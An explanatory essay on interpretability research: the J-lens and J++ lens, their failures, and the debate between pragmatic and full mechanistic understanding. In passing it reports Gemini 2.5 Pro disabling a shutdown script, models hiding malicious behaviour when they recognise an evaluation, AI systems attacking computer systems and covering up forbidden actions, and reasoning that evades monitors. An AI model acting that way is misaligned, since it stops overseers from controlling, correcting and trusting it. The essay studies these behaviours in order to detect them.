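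The researchers also checked whether other parts of the activation could have done the job. They recorded the model's activations when someone asked about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector in two. One part was a combination of 16 J-lens directions, and the other was the remainder:

| Direction used in the swap | Typical share of the concept vector's variance | New item among the five likeliest outputs |
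|---|---|---|
| Combination of 16 J-lens directions | 6% to 7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |

They made both changes the same size, so size can't explain the difference. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the relevant J-lens coordinates in later layers, its effect fell to zero. Reports about a concept therefore seem to pass through a small set of directions. The paper also found that the model's weights interact more broadly with these directions than with others, as expected if many mechanisms read from and write to them.

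That is some of the best available evidence that particular directions serve as variables in a network's computation, but it doesn't cover everything the model computes. The J-lens part of the activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance. With this part suppressed, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) also notes that the method finds variables, not the algorithms that compute them. For example, seeing "nine" followed by "seven" shows that the model subtracted two, but not which weights did the subtraction.

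Anthropic also used the lens for auditing. In tests of Claude models, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the models seemed to recognise an evaluation, and removing these representations could reveal concealed malicious behaviour. This agrees with the earlier result for Sonnet 4.5, but both results may be flawed because the removed directions may contain more than awareness of a test. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

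The most demanding test used the lens account to predict the result of a new kind of training. If models reason with representations of what they might say, teaching a model what it *would* say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when it wasn't interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and ablating their representations largely reversed the improvement. The lens account probably wouldn't have predicted this if it only described familiar activations that had no bearing on the model's reasoning.

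### Where the lens fails

The lens can miss a property the model is using. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to name the part of speech, words such as "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions. When they asked only for the next word, no such label appeared, but the model still produced an adjective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model represents and uses the property in both cases, and that the question determines whether the label enters the part of the activation that the lens reads.

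A suspicious word in the lens gives an auditor a lead, but the absence of one is not reassuring. The basic method covers only concepts that a single token can express. The results also may not hold for every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the method failed on GPT-2, a small, older model. This doesn't contradict the results for Claude, since the ability to hold a concept in mind on request tended to improve with model size in Anthropic's own tests, but it is a reason not to assume that the lens works on transformers in general.

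One source of error is the average itself. In Anthropic's October 2026 update, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights:

J₊₊ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

Suppose three equally common clusters give effects of 0.9, 1.1 and −5 for the same direction and token. The plain average is −1, which has the wrong sign for two of the three clusters. If the third cluster is noise, setting its weight to zero and the others to ½ gives an average of 1. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also calculates gradients in a way meant to make early layers more readable, and filters out spurious words.

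The result is still one linear map per layer, and in tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. The researchers presented the work as preliminary. Its success suggests that some of the original lens's errors came from poor estimates of the directions rather than from using a linear readout. But a better average won't recover a direction like b in the earlier example, whose effect depends entirely on the context.

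### The laboratories turn to nearer uses

Results like these have changed the goals of some leading groups. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced a pragmatic approach to replace full reverse-engineering. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between an SAE's sparsity and its reconstruction error, and decided in hindsight that this had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful.

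They gave an example in which simple methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

They argue more broadly that useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. They suspect that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main aspects of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition offers some support for this, since the circuits that could withstand an adversarial search were much larger than those that only gave the right answer. If the tail is always that long, an account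 of the main structure may be the best compromise available.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that the team had focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

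Directions that reveal a model's unspoken concepts are useful for two reasons, even if nobody knows how the model computes them. First, models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

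Neither statement shows that a complete decomposition is impossible. The DeepMind team said it couldn't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time. Its members also disagreed about how much of the field should pursue basic science. A commenter on the team's post objected that the most important scientific advances rarely come from people who can explain beforehand what their work will be good for. The team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but recommended that most check after a few weeks whether their ideas have produced anything testable.

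### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on both GPT-4's SAEs and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of understanding a model's mechanism. He compared the nearer-term methods to finding a bug by printing a program's intermediate values, where each experiment yields a little information and the overall picture may be misleading. He compared understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Such understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model may be scheming against its developers.

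He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future models. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until the error disappears can't tell when it will return. This answers part of the pragmatic case, because a method can pass every test on current models and still depend on a property that future models won't have.

Gao disagreed that ambitious research lacks good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and measure how much its performance drops. They can also test a proposed circuit by changing everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests. He took this as a reason to start with weaker tests and build up, although it also shows how far off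 the goal is.

Gao's evidence of progress comes from small circuits. A well-known 2022 study explained one behaviour of GPT-2 with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Gao says that the weight-sparse models can carry out behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison favours the new work because his team built its models to be readable. He also concedes that neurons and connections chosen at random from those models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

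One commenter questioned what "full understanding" could mean, since models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time only partly helps, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make the answer wrong. The commenter added that networks sometimes compensate for an ablation, which makes even approximate answers hard to trust. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that developers who optimise against a simple warning signal encourage models to evade it, and that understanding the underlying cause would be more robust.

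### When a useful summary meets new inputs

A mechanist can accept that directions predict and even cause behaviour, but still object that a summary based on them may fail in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have had this concern since the field began. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 to anticipate safety problems in future models.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' bracket circuit is the clearest example in the mechanist's favour. The researchers used the circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists. Someone who knew only that a certain signal marks nested lists would have had no reason to expect that failure. The missing "adjective" label is a related warning from a much larger model, where changing only the question made a summary omit a property that the model still used.

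Linear directions often remain useful beyond the examples used to find them. The linear probe for harmful intent kept working on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and the toxic persona latent was informative across models fine-tuned in different fields. These results don't show what would happen if a model had an incentive to avoid detection. Nanda and colleagues describe a hypothetical lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception altogether.

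Mechanistic descriptions can also fail outside the conditions that produced them, as both transcoders and the weight decomposition did in Bushnaq and colleagues' tests. In the discussion of Gao's essay, a mathematician asked whether researchers might find a valid mechanism for every small region of the data but no explanation that covers all the regions. If so, an auditor with a mechanism would still need to know whether a new input lies inside the region where the explanation holds, as would an auditor with a direction.
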